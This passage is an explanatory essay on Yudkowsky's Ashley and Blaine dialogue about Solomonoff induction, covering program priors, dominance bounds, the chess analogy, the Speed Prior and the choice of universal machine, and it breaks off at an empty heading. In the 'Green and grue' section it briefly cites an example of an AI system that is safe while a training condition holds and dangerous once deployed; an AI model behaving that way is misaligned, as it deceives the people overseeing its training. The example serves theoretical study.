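# Yudkowsky's Ashley and Blaine dialogue on Solomonoff induction as the ideal of reasoning from evidence

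## The dialogue and the rule it explains

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical rule for predicting what comes next in a sequence from what has come so far. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. The rule treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data. Shorter programs get more weight at first, and as data arrive, the weight shifts towards the programs that predicted them well. Running it would take unlimited computing power, so its admirers study it as an ideal standard for judging more ordinary ways of learning from evidence.

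Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, explained Solomonoff induction in a long dialogue between two fictional characters: Blaine, who is enthusiastic about the rule, and Ashley, a computer scientist who has never heard of it and suspects a swindle. The dialogue appeared in December 2015 on Arbital, a website of mathematical and technical explanations. It was written as an introduction to Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Solomonoff induction* (2015), which dates from that August and covers the same ground in two paragraphs. In March 2021 Rob Bensinger, whom Yudkowsky had asked to tidy up and republish his Arbital writing, cross-posted the dialogue to the forum LessWrong as *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*.

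The Arbital text still ends with a promise that Ashley and Blaine will return to discuss AIXI, an ideal agent that uses the rule to choose its actions, "once that section is up". The LessWrong wiki, which now carries Yudkowsky's *Solomonoff induction*, has a tab for this dialogue but none for a sequel, so it seems Yudkowsky never published one.

### A life as one sequence

Blaine begins by asking for the next number in the sequence 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29. Ashley answers 47, because each number is the sum of the two before it, but doubts that this has much to do with learning about the world. Ashley grants that one could ask whether the sun will rise tomorrow by writing down a 1 for every day it rose, but objects that a programmer has then already done the hard part by deciding what to record.

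Blaine's reply is to record everything. A webcam frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, with 32 bits of colour for each pixel, is a number about 66 million bits long, and one second of video at sixty frames a second is about 4 gigabits. All the signals that a person's eyes, ears and other senses have delivered since before birth, laid end to end, form the same sort of string. A factual question then becomes a question about how the string continues. Ashley's test case is whether Canada will invade the United States. Blaine restates this as how probable it is, given everything Ashley has ever seen, that visual data encoding a headline about the invasion will arrive in the next 300 million seconds, or nine and a half years.

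Dust specks and quantum noise alone make it impossible to predict a whole frame exactly, so the rule gives a probability to every possible next frame. This requires a table with 2 to the power of 66 million entries. Blaine accepts this because the thought experiment allows unlimited computing power, but switches to predicting one bit at a time for simplicity.

### Programs as hypotheses

In the version Blaine prefers, a hypothesis is a program that reads the bits so far and outputs a probability that the next bit will be 1. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to each bit in a sequence yields the probability of the whole sequence. A program for a fair coin gives one half at every flip, so it assigns 1/32 to any particular sequence of five flips without having to guess the sequence.

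The dialogue's main example is Laplace's rule of succession. Roll a ball along a table and let it stop at a random point, then roll five more and note on which side of the original each one stops. Suppose four stop to the left and one to the right. How likely is the next ball to stop on the left? Ashley solves this by counting. The six balls now lie in some order, and a seventh is equally likely to end up in any of the seven gaps between or beyond them. Five of those gaps are to the left of the original ball, so the answer is 5/7. In general, after M results of one kind and N of the other, the probability that the next result is of the first kind is

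$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

Blaine writes this as one line of Python that counts the ones and zeros so far and returns the fraction. The line assigns a probability to every sequence. A single 0 gets 1/2, the string 00 gets 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the string 01 gets 1/6, and 000 gets 1/4.

A different rule suits a barrel that started with ten white and ten green balls. After M white and N green balls have been drawn, the probability that the next is white is (10 − M)/(20 − M − N). Each white ball drawn makes another less likely, whereas under Laplace's rule it makes another more likely. Blaine concludes that there is no sharp border between rules for predicting the world and rules by which the world behaves. When Ashley objects that a map is not the territory, Blaine retreats slightly to the claim that each good way of computing predictions works well in some kind of world.

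### Weighing programs against each other

To show how evidence shifts the weight between hypotheses, Ashley takes three hypotheses about a barrel and supposes that the first draw is green and the second is white. Ashley makes up starting odds of 3:2:1 for the hypotheses. Bayes's rule then multiplies each hypothesis's starting weight by the probability of those draws under that hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Probability of green, then white | Product |
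|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown mix of colours (Laplace's rule) | 3 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Ten white, ten green | 2 | 10/20 × 10/19, about 1/4 | about 1/2 |
| Colours always alternate | 1 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 |

After two draws, the odds have gone from 3:2:1 to 1:1:1. To predict the third draw, one averages the hypotheses' predictions, using the new odds as weights. Laplace's rule and the ten-and-ten rule each give green a probability of 1/2, and alternation gives it 1, so the combined forecast is about 2/3. Both online versions of the dialogue print 9/19 where the table has 10/19. The table's figure is correct because nineteen balls remain after a green one is drawn, and ten of them are white. With either figure, the probability of the two draws together rounds to 1/4, so the misprint doesn't change the result. Without rounding, the odds are 19:20:19.

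Ashley still feels that Laplace's rule is the wiser choice here. Blaine answers that the feeling comes from knowing about barrels. A mind that had only ever seen the two bits 1 and 0 would find a universe of alternating bits no less reasonable than one with an unknown frequency.

### The prior and the full formula

A hypothesis's prior is its probability before any evidence. Solomonoff proposed setting the prior by the length of the program, so that a program of L bits gets 2 to the power of minus L. There are 32 strings of five bits, so each five-bit program gets 1/32. If Laplace's rule took 16 bits to write, which Ashley thinks optimistic, its prior would be 1/65,536. Programs are written in the language of some universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and their length depends on which machine one picks.

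Taken literally, the proposal fails because the probabilities add up to more than 1. Ashley points out that the programs 0, 1 and 01 would get 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 1.25. The two programs of length one contribute 1 in total, the four of length two contribute another 1, and so on, so the sum over all programs is infinite. The usual remedy is to require that the programs be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. For example, if 0111 is a valid program, 01110 cannot be.

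The easiest way to see why this works is with a picture that Bédard (2025) uses in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* to prove the general result, known as Kraft's inequality. Each program stands for the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. The program 0 then covers the half of the line from 0 to 1/2, the program 10 covers the quarter from 1/2 to 3/4, and any program of L bits covers a stretch of length 2 to the minus L. Two stretches overlap only if one program begins with the other, as 01 begins with 0. Prefix-free programs therefore cover separate stretches of a line of length 1, so their priors cannot add up to more than 1. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 together cover the whole line.

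With that settled, Blaine can write down the whole rule:

$$\mathrm{Sol}(s_1 \ldots s_n) = \sum_{\mathrm{prog} \in \mathcal{P}} 2^{-\mathrm{length}(\mathrm{prog})} \prod_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{InterpretProb}\big(\mathrm{prog}(s_1 \ldots s_{j-1}),\, s_j\big)$$

$$P(s_{n+1}=1 \mid s_1 \ldots s_n) = \frac{\mathrm{Sol}(s_1 \ldots s_n 1)}{\mathrm{Sol}(s_1 \ldots s_n 1) + \mathrm{Sol}(s_1 \ldots s_n 0)}$$

The bits seen so far are $s_1$ to $s_n$, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all programs. The term $\mathrm{prog}(s_1 \ldots s_{j-1})$ is the number that a program outputs after reading the first j − 1 bits. InterpretProb converts that number into the program's probability for the jth bit, which is the number itself if the bit was 1 and one minus the number if it was 0. The product multiplies these probabilities across all n positions to give the program's probability for the entire sequence. The sum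 adds the results for all programs, each weighted by the program's prior, to give the mixture. The lower line forecasts the next bit by comparing the mixture's values for the sequence with a 1 added and with a 0 added.

Updating needs no separate step, because a program that predicts badly has a shrinking product and so counts for less and less in the sum. The order in which the infinitely many programs are added, which briefly worries Ashley, does not affect the sum, because every term is nonnegative and the total cannot exceed 1.

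Some programs, given some inputs, run forever and never output a number. The LessWrong version of the dialogue adds a line that sets InterpretProb to 0 whenever a program fails to halt. Such a program gives zero probability to both a 1 and a 0, so its weight drops out of the sum. Suppose that a program with weight 1/2 gives the next bit a 0.9 chance of being 1, while a program with weight 1/4 hangs. The two weights total 0.75, but the mixture gives 0.45 to a 1 and 0.05 to a 0, which total only 0.5. The missing 0.25 is the hanging program's weight. Mathematicians call an assignment that loses probability in this way a semimeasure. Blaine's lower formula corrects the loss by dividing by the remaining total, so that 0.45 out of 0.5 becomes 0.9. Nobody can remove all the hanging programs beforehand, because no ordinary program can identify them all.

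### Dominance

The best-known property of the mixture follows almost immediately from its definition. Take any program, let L be its length in bits, and write P(x) for the probability it gives to a sequence x. Then

$$\mathrm{Sol}(x) \ge 2^{-L} P(x)$$

$$-\log_2 \mathrm{Sol}(x) \le L - \log_2 P(x)$$

The upper line holds because $2^{-L}P(x)$ is one of the terms summed in the mixture and no term is negative. Taking logarithms and changing signs gives the lower line. The negative base-2 logarithm of a probability measures error in bits. A forecaster who gave probability 1/2 to what happened incurs one bit of error, one who gave it 1/4 incurs two, and one who was certain of it incurs none. Because probabilities multiply along a sequence, the bits of error add up. So the mixture's total error, on any sequence of any length, exceeds that of any program in it by at most the length of that program,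 a property called dominance.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, and Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, both prove the bound in much this way. The proof assumes nothing about where the sequence comes from, and a single program can still predict a particular sequence better than the mixture does. Young's example is an endless string of zeros, on which a machine that prints only zeros makes no error, while the mixture always makes some. The bound still holds after correcting for the probability lost to programs that hang, because, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out, the corrected probabilities are never smaller than the original ones.

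Blaine applies the bound to a newborn. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, and Blaine guesses that 7.5 of those, or perhaps 75, tell an infant's brain how to wire itself. If the baby is treated as a program of 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits, then the mixture's total error over a lifetime of sensory data can exceed the baby's by at most 600 million bits. Video at 4 gigabits a second delivers that many bits in about 0.15 seconds.

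From this Blaine infers that after one second of video the mixture would predict the vast majority of pixels in the next frame at least as well as the baby. The bound doesn't guarantee this, because it limits the total extra error but not when the errors occur. Six hundred million bits would allow the mixture to lose a full bit to the baby for every bit of data in nine complete frames, which could come in the first second or in the fortieth year. Blaine also says each bit is lost "permanently", which is not quite right, because the mixture can regain bits wherever it predicts better than the baby, and lose them again later. The bound does imply that the average extra error per bit of data shrinks towards zero, or below it, as the data accumulate.

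### Fixed outputs or probabilities

Ashley had first guessed that a hypothesis would be a program that prints a definite sequence. Blaine says that a version of the rule works this way and gives the same answers, but when Ashley asks why, Blaine replies, "I confess I can't quite see why". Turing machines contain no source of chance, so it is odd that programs that each print one fixed string could stand in for the hypothesis that a coin is fair.

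A reader's comment below the Arbital page supplies the main idea: a program can itself contain the noise in the data. For a thousand flips of a fair coin, a short program that gives each flip a probability of one half accumulates a thousand bits of error. A program that prints the exact flips makes no error but has to contain a thousand bits of recorded results. In the mixture, an extra bit of length and an extra bit of error each halve a program's contribution, so the two programs contribute about equally.

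To make this exact, the deterministic version uses a universal machine that reads a sequence of fair coin flips from left to right and never erases what it has printed. The prior probability of a string is the chance that the output begins with that string. A given input of k bits turns up with probability 2 to the minus k, so short inputs again count for most. A prefix-free header at the start of the input selects a machine to simulate, and the simulated machine reads the remaining flips as its own input. For example, the header might select a machine that reads flips in pairs and prints 0 if both are 0, and 1 otherwise. Three of the four possible pairs produce a 1, so the inputs with that header reproduce the hypothesis of a biased coin with a 3/4 chance of 1. The weight of this hypothesis is 2 to the minus the header's length. The machine is deterministic, and the probability of an output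 is the share of inputs that lead to it.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved the general result. Grouping the inputs by header, as in the example, turns every prior of the deterministic kind into a mixture of probabilistic hypotheses. For the converse, they build a machine whose headers match the weights of a given mixture. A hypothesis with weight 3/8 gets a two-bit header and a three-bit header, since 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The deterministic and mixture constructions therefore yield exactly the same set of priors, whereas earlier work had shown only that they agree to within a constant factor. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* restates the grouping step by saying that running random code has the same effect as drawing a probabilistic law, with simple laws favoured, and then drawing the data from that law.

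Blaine's phrase "the same" needs qualifying. The theorem equates two families of priors, but someone who keeps one programming language and switches from the probabilistic version to the deterministic one may get different forecasts, because the switch can change the weights. The two accounts also differ in which hypotheses they include. Blaine's programs must finish and output a number or lose their weight, whereas Wood and colleagues allow any hypothesis whose probabilities a program can approximate more and more closely from below, even if the program never finishes.

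## Blaine's case for the rule as an ideal

### What an unusable solution is worth

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Blaine uses a story about chess to explain why anyone should study it. In the 1830s, audiences in American cities watched the Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay working out where the player was hiding, and argued in passing that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that a machine such as Charles Babbage's calculating engine can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before. Chess moves, he argued, don't follow necessarily from one another, and the replies depend on the opponent's will.

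Blaine fairly summarizes the argument of Poe's essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, reprinted in Pollin (1997), *April 1836 (Texts)*, but gives the wrong date, 1833. In its publication history of the essay, the Edgar Allan Poe Society of Baltimore dates the writing to late 1835 or early 1836 and publication to April 1836. Yudkowsky's separate Arbital page on the episode, *Mechanical Turk (example)*, also gives 1836.

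Poe noticed that chess is hard because the possible moves keep branching, but he missed that a machine can, in principle, follow every branch. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explained how. The machine lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until every line of play ends. It then works backwards from the wins, draws and losses, assuming that each side always picks its best option. Every line does end, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon estimated that there are 10^120 lines of play, which would take a machine checking a million a second more than 10^90 years. The paper therefore also proposes a practical scheme, in which the machine looks only a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a rough formula that counts a queen as nine points and a rook as five. In 1997, after 47 years of improvements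 to both the searching and the scoring, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Blaine concludes that Shannon, unlike Poe, understood the task in 1950, decades before a machine beat a chess champion. He argues that people who cannot say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power are confused about what the problem is, and that Solomonoff removed that confusion for reasoning from evidence. Ashley objects that any AI crank can claim that a program would be brilliant on a computer too big to build. Blaine answers that theorems show how well Solomonoff's rule would perform, so nobody has to take its powers on trust.

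Babbage did not share Poe's confusion, though Blaine says humanity took a hundred years to get from that confusion to Shannon's clarity. The Spectator reported in July 1864 that Babbage thought automatons could in principle play every game of skill, and had made some progress towards one for noughts and crosses. Babbage also believed machines might find perfect play at chess, according to American Heritage's *1873 One Hundred And Twenty-five Years Ago* (1998).

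In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's dialogue, a reader called gjm raises a more serious objection. Perfect chess takes a finite amount of computation, and even a clockwork machine looking a couple of moves ahead would have refuted Poe. Solomonoff induction takes an infinite amount, so a sceptic can reply that no possible technology could reason this way. Considering only programs up to some maximum length makes the task finite, but gjm thinks any version large enough to be useful would still be too much for a computer made from the whole observable universe. Its users also couldn't tell how close they had come to the ideal, because a short program that has printed nothing so far might yet turn out to predict well. By gjm's count, Solomonoff took only the first of five steps from having no idea to having a practical method.

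Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, use the same chess analogy and anticipate this objection. They argue that the difference between an impossible computation and a hopelessly long one matters little in practice, because people can only use approximations either way. They concede that useful approximations may be easier to find when the exact computation is possible but too long.

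John Maxwell, another commenter, doubts that chess is a typical case. One can "solve" the problem of sorting a list by trying every possible order until one is sorted. But a list of twenty items has about 2.4 quintillion orders, and practical sorting programs work nothing like this. The commenter Optimization Process replies that this method is still a step up from being unable to write any sorting program. That seems right, because writing even the wasteful program requires saying exactly what a sorted list is. It's still unclear whether the wasteful method helps in finding a good one. There is at least one encouraging case for Solomonoff induction. Rathmanner and Hutter describe context tree weighting, a data-compression algorithm that averages over an enormous family of simple forecasting rules and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. It computes this average exactly and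 quickly, though the family is tiny compared with the set of all programs.

Blaine's test for confusion also has exceptions. The commenter Bunthut seems to understand well what it means to find the highest value of an arbitrary bounded function, although there may be no algorithm that always finds it. Yudkowsky lists further dangers in *Unbounded analysis*, a general defence of the approach on GreaterWrong. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes go unnoticed, and it is easy to simplify away the confusing part of the problem. One warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write.

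### The comparison with Terence Tao

Ashley doubts that a simple rule could match Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, when nobody knows how his mind works. Blaine replies that nobody needs to know, because if a computer could simulate Tao, some program in the mixture does so, and dominance limits how much worse the mixture's predictions can be than that program's. Blaine supposes that the simulation takes a petabyte to specify and concludes that the mixture can make at most a quadrillion bits of error relative to Tao. The limit should be 8 quadrillion bits, because a petabyte is a quadrillion bytes of eight bits each.

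At the webcam's rate of 4 gigabits a second, 8 quadrillion bits take about 23 days to arrive, so the bound allows the mixture to lose a full bit to Tao on every bit of video for that long. Ashley also recalls an estimate that the visual system quickly reduces its input to about one megabit a second. At that rate the same amount of data takes 250 years to arrive, so the bound guarantees nothing within a human lifetime. The bound also doesn't help with a test Ashley proposes, in which a box outputs Shakespeare with numbers in place of letters, because the whole of *Hamlet*, at fewer than five bits a letter, comes to less than a million bits.

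The bound guarantees that Tao cannot keep gaining on the mixture for ever. Blaine expects the mixture to catch up far sooner than the bound requires, because a very short program could describe a universe with simple physics and run it long enough for a civilisation much cleverer than Tao to arise and make the forecasts. Blaine admits that it isn't obvious how to extract good forecasts from such a civilisation. Blaine's expectation is a guess about what short programs can do, and the theorem does not support it.

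Ashley asks what use an ideal is if it will never fit inside the universe. Blaine thinks it corrects the common mistake of assuming there is little more to learn from the data one already has. People could instead ask what a perfect reasoner would conclude from their evidence. Ashley suggests that imagining one vast civilisation would do as well. Blaine answers that only a set containing every way of computing can guarantee that no reasoner anyone might think of, Tao included, stays ahead of the ideal indefinitely.

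Blaine gives this as one of three examples where it matters that simplicity means program length, but it shows only that every program must have some weight. A prior that ignored length but gave every program some weight would also limit the mixture's extra error, though the limit would be different.

### Counting code instead of stars

Program length matters more in Blaine's example from astronomy. When someone first suggested that the hazy patches seen through telescopes were distant galaxies, opponents objected that this would mean a vast number of extra stars. They invoked Occam's razor, the maxim that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity. Ashley replies that the razor applies to kinds of things, not individual things. Blaine agrees but says that anyone who holds this view should be able to explain why.

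Probability has to be shared out among alternatives. Each extra line of code is a choice among many possible lines, so it lowers the program's probability. Running for longer or filling more memory involves no such choice. Blaine gives the example of a library of all possible books. A short program can print the whole library, but a program that prints one particular book usually has to contain about as much information as the book. Similarly, a hundred billion stars add little to a program's length if simple laws produce them, and add a lot only if the program must list where each one is. Ashley adds that astronomers saw only a haze. A huge number of arrangements of stars would produce the same haze, and the probabilities of all of them count in favour of galaxies.

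Blaine makes the same argument about quantum mechanics. Physicists describe a quantum system by a wavefunction, which covers many possible outcomes at once. On collapse interpretations, the wavefunction shrinks to one outcome when someone measures the system. On the many-worlds interpretation, it never collapses, and every outcome happens in some branch of reality. Some critics say that the extra worlds violate Occam's razor. Blaine replies that collapse adds a line of code and saves only memory and running time.

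This is a good answer to the complaint about the number of worlds, but it doesn't show that many-worlds has the shorter program. The programs in Solomonoff's mixture have to predict what one observer sees. A program that computed every branch would be like the program that prints every book, and would need more code to pick out the observer's data or give probabilities for it. Yudkowsky seems aware of the difficulty, because he writes in an aside in the Arbital text that memory and running time carry no penalty "unless we need a leverage prior", meaning an extra penalty on the hypothesis of being one particular agent inside a huge computation.

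### The Speed Prior

Ashley wonders whether some prejudice against extremely large universes might be sensible. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a prior, the Speed Prior, which makes a program less probable the longer it runs. Blaine objects that nothing justifies the penalty, since running time involves no choice among alternatives, and that the prior "assigns probability zero to quantum mechanics".

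The second objection is an exaggeration. Blaine treats the Speed Prior together with a related measure due to Leonid Levin, which Rathmanner and Hutter define as

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\mathrm{length}(p) + \log(\mathrm{time}(p)) : U(p) = x\}.$$

Here U is the universal machine, and the minimum is over all programs p that output x. A program's penalty is its length plus the logarithm of its running time. Blaine's example is a quantum computer with a million qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. If simulating it on an ordinary computer takes about 2^1,000,000 steps, as many researchers suspect, the logarithm adds about a million bits to the penalty. This reduces the hypothesis's prior probability by a factor of 2^1,000,000, leaving it extremely small but not zero. Blaine compares this to believing in laws of physics with a million separate equations, but a million bits is only 125 kilobytes,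 one eight-billionth of the petabyte that Blaine allows for Tao.

Evidence could outweigh a penalty of that size. The million-bit penalty applies only once, while the hypothesis's advantage can grow each time someone uses the quantum computer. Suppose that on each run it predicts the output one bit better than any faster program does. A million runs take a million times as long to simulate as one, but this adds only 20 bits to the logarithm of the simulation time. The hypothesis would therefore make up the penalty after slightly more than a million runs.

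Blaine's objection is stronger for larger systems. The visible universe has about 10^80 atoms, and an exact simulation of their joint wavefunction might carry a penalty of 10^80 bits or more. A century of webcam video comes to about 10^19 bits. Random guessing loses only one bit per bit of data, so even perfect prediction of that video could not offset the penalty. The Speed Prior would always favor an approximation that needs less computation. That may matter little to someone who only wants forecasts, since the approximation could predict nearly as well, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether the full wavefunction is real.

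### Rainbows and reused code

Blaine's remaining example compares two explanations of rainbows. One is that Jehovah put them in the sky as a sign that the Flood would never return, and the other is that raindrops bend sunlight. (The dialogue calls the bending diffraction, but as a reader of the Arbital page pointed out, it is refraction.) A child can follow the first explanation, while the optics takes years of study. Blaine says that ease of understanding is a misleading measure of simplicity, because any programmer who understands the optics can simulate it in a short program, while a program for Jehovah would have to include an entire mind, with memory, beliefs and anger.

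Ashley replies that the same reasoning would count against Abraham Lincoln, whose brain had a hundred trillion connections. For anyone who already believes in human minds, one more adds little complexity because a program can reuse its code, and the same should be true of a humanlike god. Blaine concedes this and makes the narrower claim that refraction is not a complex explanation just because people find it hard to learn. Blaine then counts the reuse of code as another merit of Solomonoff induction.

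Blaine could have argued more strongly. Code for human minds can be reused only if the best program contains such code. A program that consists of the laws of physics produces people when it runs, but has no separate section for minds to copy and modify. Refraction also fits the evidence about rainbows better, because it predicts that the bow appears opposite the sun, at a fixed angle and with its colours in a fixed order. A story about a divine promise predicts none of these details, so it incurs more bits of error with every rainbow.

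### Seventeen pieces of advice

Asked for practical lessons, Blaine improvises a list of seventeen. Some restate the rule itself, such as the advice to forecast with all the explanations at once instead of only the best. Others go beyond it, such as the advice not to give a conclusion an extra penalty for seeming weird if it follows from simple rules that fit the evidence. Blaine also says that a reasoner who has learned a language such as differential equations for one purpose can use it to describe other things more briefly, and warns against special rules, such as one that puts some part of reality off limits to science.

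Much of this would follow from Bayesian reasoning with almost any sensible prior. The advice to ignore how much computation a universe requires depends most on program length. The claim that reasoners cannot choose how much probability a belief ideally deserves is in some tension with the claim that logic cannot fix prior probabilities absolutely.

### The scholarly version

Rathmanner and Hutter make a bolder claim than Blaine does. They argue that Solomonoff solved the problem of reasoning from evidence in much the same sense that classical logic solved the problem of deductive reasoning. In their account, the rule combines Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation consistent with the facts, Occam's preference for the simplest, Bayes's method of updating on evidence, and a precise and very broad class of explanations supplied by Turing's theory of computation.

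Solomonoff induction also avoids a problem with Laplace's rule of succession. After n black ravens and no others, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) that the next k ravens are all black. This falls towards zero as k grows, so no number of black ravens can make it probable that all ravens in an endless series are black. Solomonoff's mixture includes a short program that predicts black every time and has some weight from the start. With each black raven, the probability that all are black rises towards 1.

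Besides dominance, the treatise gives results on how quickly the rule learns. If a program of K bits generates the data exactly, the probabilities that the rule gives to wrong answers add up to at most about 0.69 K, however long the sequence. If the data are random but follow some computable law, the rule's forecasts converge on those of the law. Another bound covers future errors. Suppose the data are one complicated picture of a million bits, repeated forever. The bound for the whole sequence allows errors on the order of a million, but after the picture has appeared once, the bound on future errors is very small, because the rule only has to learn that the picture repeats.

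The rule has at least one odd property. After a long run of ones, it gives a zero slightly more probability if the length of the run is a simple number. For example, a zero is more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because "a million ones, then zeros" takes less code to write. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this as reasonable caution and note that both probabilities are almost negligible. But they concede that the rule may be optimal only in the long run, that other methods may beat it on short sequences, and that the approximations available in 2011 were either crude or still too slow to use.

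## Does the rule settle what to believe?

On the standard Bayesian view, nothing can justify a prior absolutely. As Sterkenburg describes this view, rationality requires people's probabilities to be consistent with each other and to change correctly with evidence, but it doesn't determine which probabilities they start with. Machine-learning researchers similarly accept that every learner needs an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that help it on some kinds of data and hurt it on others. If that is right, no prior is universal, and nobody has to accept Solomonoff's.

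Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, defend Solomonoff induction, but they also give an example of the problem it faces. An unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Someone has seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and wants to predict what it does to 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and one nineteenth of them give each possible answer. A person who began by treating all functions as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about 0. Most people would guess that the function leaves every number unchanged. But a function that turns x into the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 fits just as well, and it turns 0 into 9.

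Experience cannot supply the missing preference, because learning which functions tend to turn up is another learning problem of the same form. Evolution cannot supply it either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with one fixed function and killed by any wrong answer. If all functions are equally common at the start, the creatures that survive the tests on 4, 8 and 11 do no better than chance on 0.

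### Why complicated hypotheses must become improbable

Blaine argues that some preference for simplicity is compulsory. Suppose that every program gets a probability above zero and that the probabilities add up to no more than 1. Then at most 99 programs can have a probability of 1% or more, because a hundred would leave nothing for the rest. Every program longer than the longest of these has a probability below 1%. The same reasoning works for one in a million or any other threshold above zero, so the probabilities must shrink towards zero as the programs get longer.

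The argument is valid, but it works for any measure of complexity that puts a finite number of hypotheses at each level, not just program length. Ashley makes this objection in the Arbital dialogue, adding that one could count "surface wheels and gears" instead. Blaine replies that Solomonoff induction deserves credit for inspiring the argument, since Yudkowsky invented or reinvented it after thinking about the theory. Solomonoff induction may deserve that credit, but this doesn't show that the argument depends on program length.

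The argument also constrains probabilities only at the far end of the list. A prior could make each of the first trillion programs more probable than the one before, with probabilities declining only after that. Swapping the probabilities of any two programs, or any two million, doesn't change the conclusion.

### Rigging the machine

Early in the dialogue, Ashley mentions a crank who claimed online that the prior probability of Canada invading the United States was about 10%, and asks whether Solomonoff induction could show that this is a mathematical error. Blaine says that the rule does fix the number in principle, "up to a choice of universal Turing machine". Ashley later returns to this qualification, arguing that there are infinitely many languages in which to measure a program's length, so the crank can still choose one that makes the rule predict the invasion.

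Ashley is right about this. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Jan Leike and Hutter that, once the length of the sequences is fixed, one can get any distribution of probability over them by choosing a suitable machine. Averaging over all the machines doesn't remove the choice, because one then has to choose their weights. Young proves that this averaging produces exactly the same set of priors as before.

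Blaine replies that a good theory of reasoning cannot stop people from making mistakes but can make the mistakes more obvious. To test this, Ashley designs a machine for someone with blind faith that the next bit will be 1. On this machine, the one-bit code 0 runs a program that always assigns a 99% probability to a 1, while Laplace's rule takes 200 bits. The code 10 runs the machine itself, so the machine is simple by its own standard.

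Now suppose that the data are half ones and half zeros. Compared with a forecast of one half, the blind program gains a factor of 1.98, or 0.99 bits, on each 1. It loses a factor of 50, or 5.64 bits, on each 0. On average it loses about 2.33 bits per item. It starts 199 bits ahead, and Laplace's rule uses up about three more bits in learning that the frequency is one half. The blind program therefore falls behind after about 87 items. (Blaine rounds the loss to two bits an item and gets 100.)

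Ashley concludes that keeping up a delusion takes extreme disbelief in every alternative, and in every other machine on which an alternative would have a short code, not just strong faith in one hypothesis. The table shows how long the blind program can stay ahead of a rival that needs more code, at Blaine's rate of 60 items a second.

| Rival hypothesis | Blind program's head start | Items until it falls behind | Time |
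|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 199 bits | 87 | 1.5 seconds |
| Fair coin | 2 billion bits | 860 million | 5½ months |
| Fair coin | 1 trillion bits | 430 billion | 227 years |

Blaine points out that a believer who loses with the two-billion-bit machine cannot then claim to have meant the trillion-bit one, because changing a prior after seeing the evidence breaks the rules of probability. But someone who chose the trillion-bit machine at the start would break no rule and could stay deluded for life. Blaine accepts that Solomonoff induction doesn't rule out a bad prior, but says that anyone who holds one can be forced to produce "a downright embarrassing Universal Turing Machine".

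Ashley still hopes for a more objective sense of "complicated". Blaine suggests that reasonable machines are those that somebody could build from a few parts under our laws of physics. He asks a person who doubts that physics is any guide to simplicity only to give this suggestion a probability of at least 2^(−1,000,000). If such machines do predict better, by one bit for each bit of data, then a million bits of data will offset the low starting probability. The webcam delivers that many in a quarter of a millisecond. Blaine thinks that going below this threshold would be special pleading and would violate Cromwell's rule, the maxim that nothing possible should get a probability of zero. Strictly, any number above zero obeys Cromwell's rule, so the threshold is a judgement about how stubborn a reasonable person can be. Ashley notices that the argument again doesn't depend on computation,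 since it would work for any principle of induction that started above the threshold.

### Green and grue

The blind program is easy to rule out because it keeps making bad forecasts, but it is harder to rule out a hypothesis that fits everything seen so far as well as its rival does. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colors for the next one.

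Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, puts the puzzle in terms of predicting the next bit after ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a programming language with "ten zeros, then ones" as a basic command, the second program could be shorter. Nothing in Solomonoff's theory favours Python, the more natural choice, over the "gruesome" language. Blaine's calculation doesn't help, because neither program has made an error yet.

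The crank can use the same trick by choosing a machine that gives a short code to "everything goes on as usual until next March, and then Canada invades". This machine is embarrassing in Blaine's sense, but all the data of Ashley's life fit that program perfectly. No evidence will count against it before March, whereas a prediction of an invasion every day would soon fail. Ebtekar and colleagues give a version about AI safety. If some condition holds throughout an AI system's training but fails once people start using the system, training on safe answers fits "safe while the condition holds, dangerous otherwise" as well as it fits "safe".

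The limit argument partly addresses this problem. As the run of zeros grows, the programs that switch to ones later have less and less total probability. So, as with the black ravens, a long enough run will make any of Solomonoff's priors confident of another zero. But the length needed depends on the machine and could be ten zeros or 10^100.

One recent defence, *Realism about the external world* (2026), counts something as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine. For example, the probability of another 1 approaches certainty as a run of ones gets longer. This removes the arbitrariness but also most of what Blaine offered Ashley, because different machines can still give different probabilities for the invasion after one lifetime of data. The theory would therefore predict no particular figure.

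### Convergence and its limits

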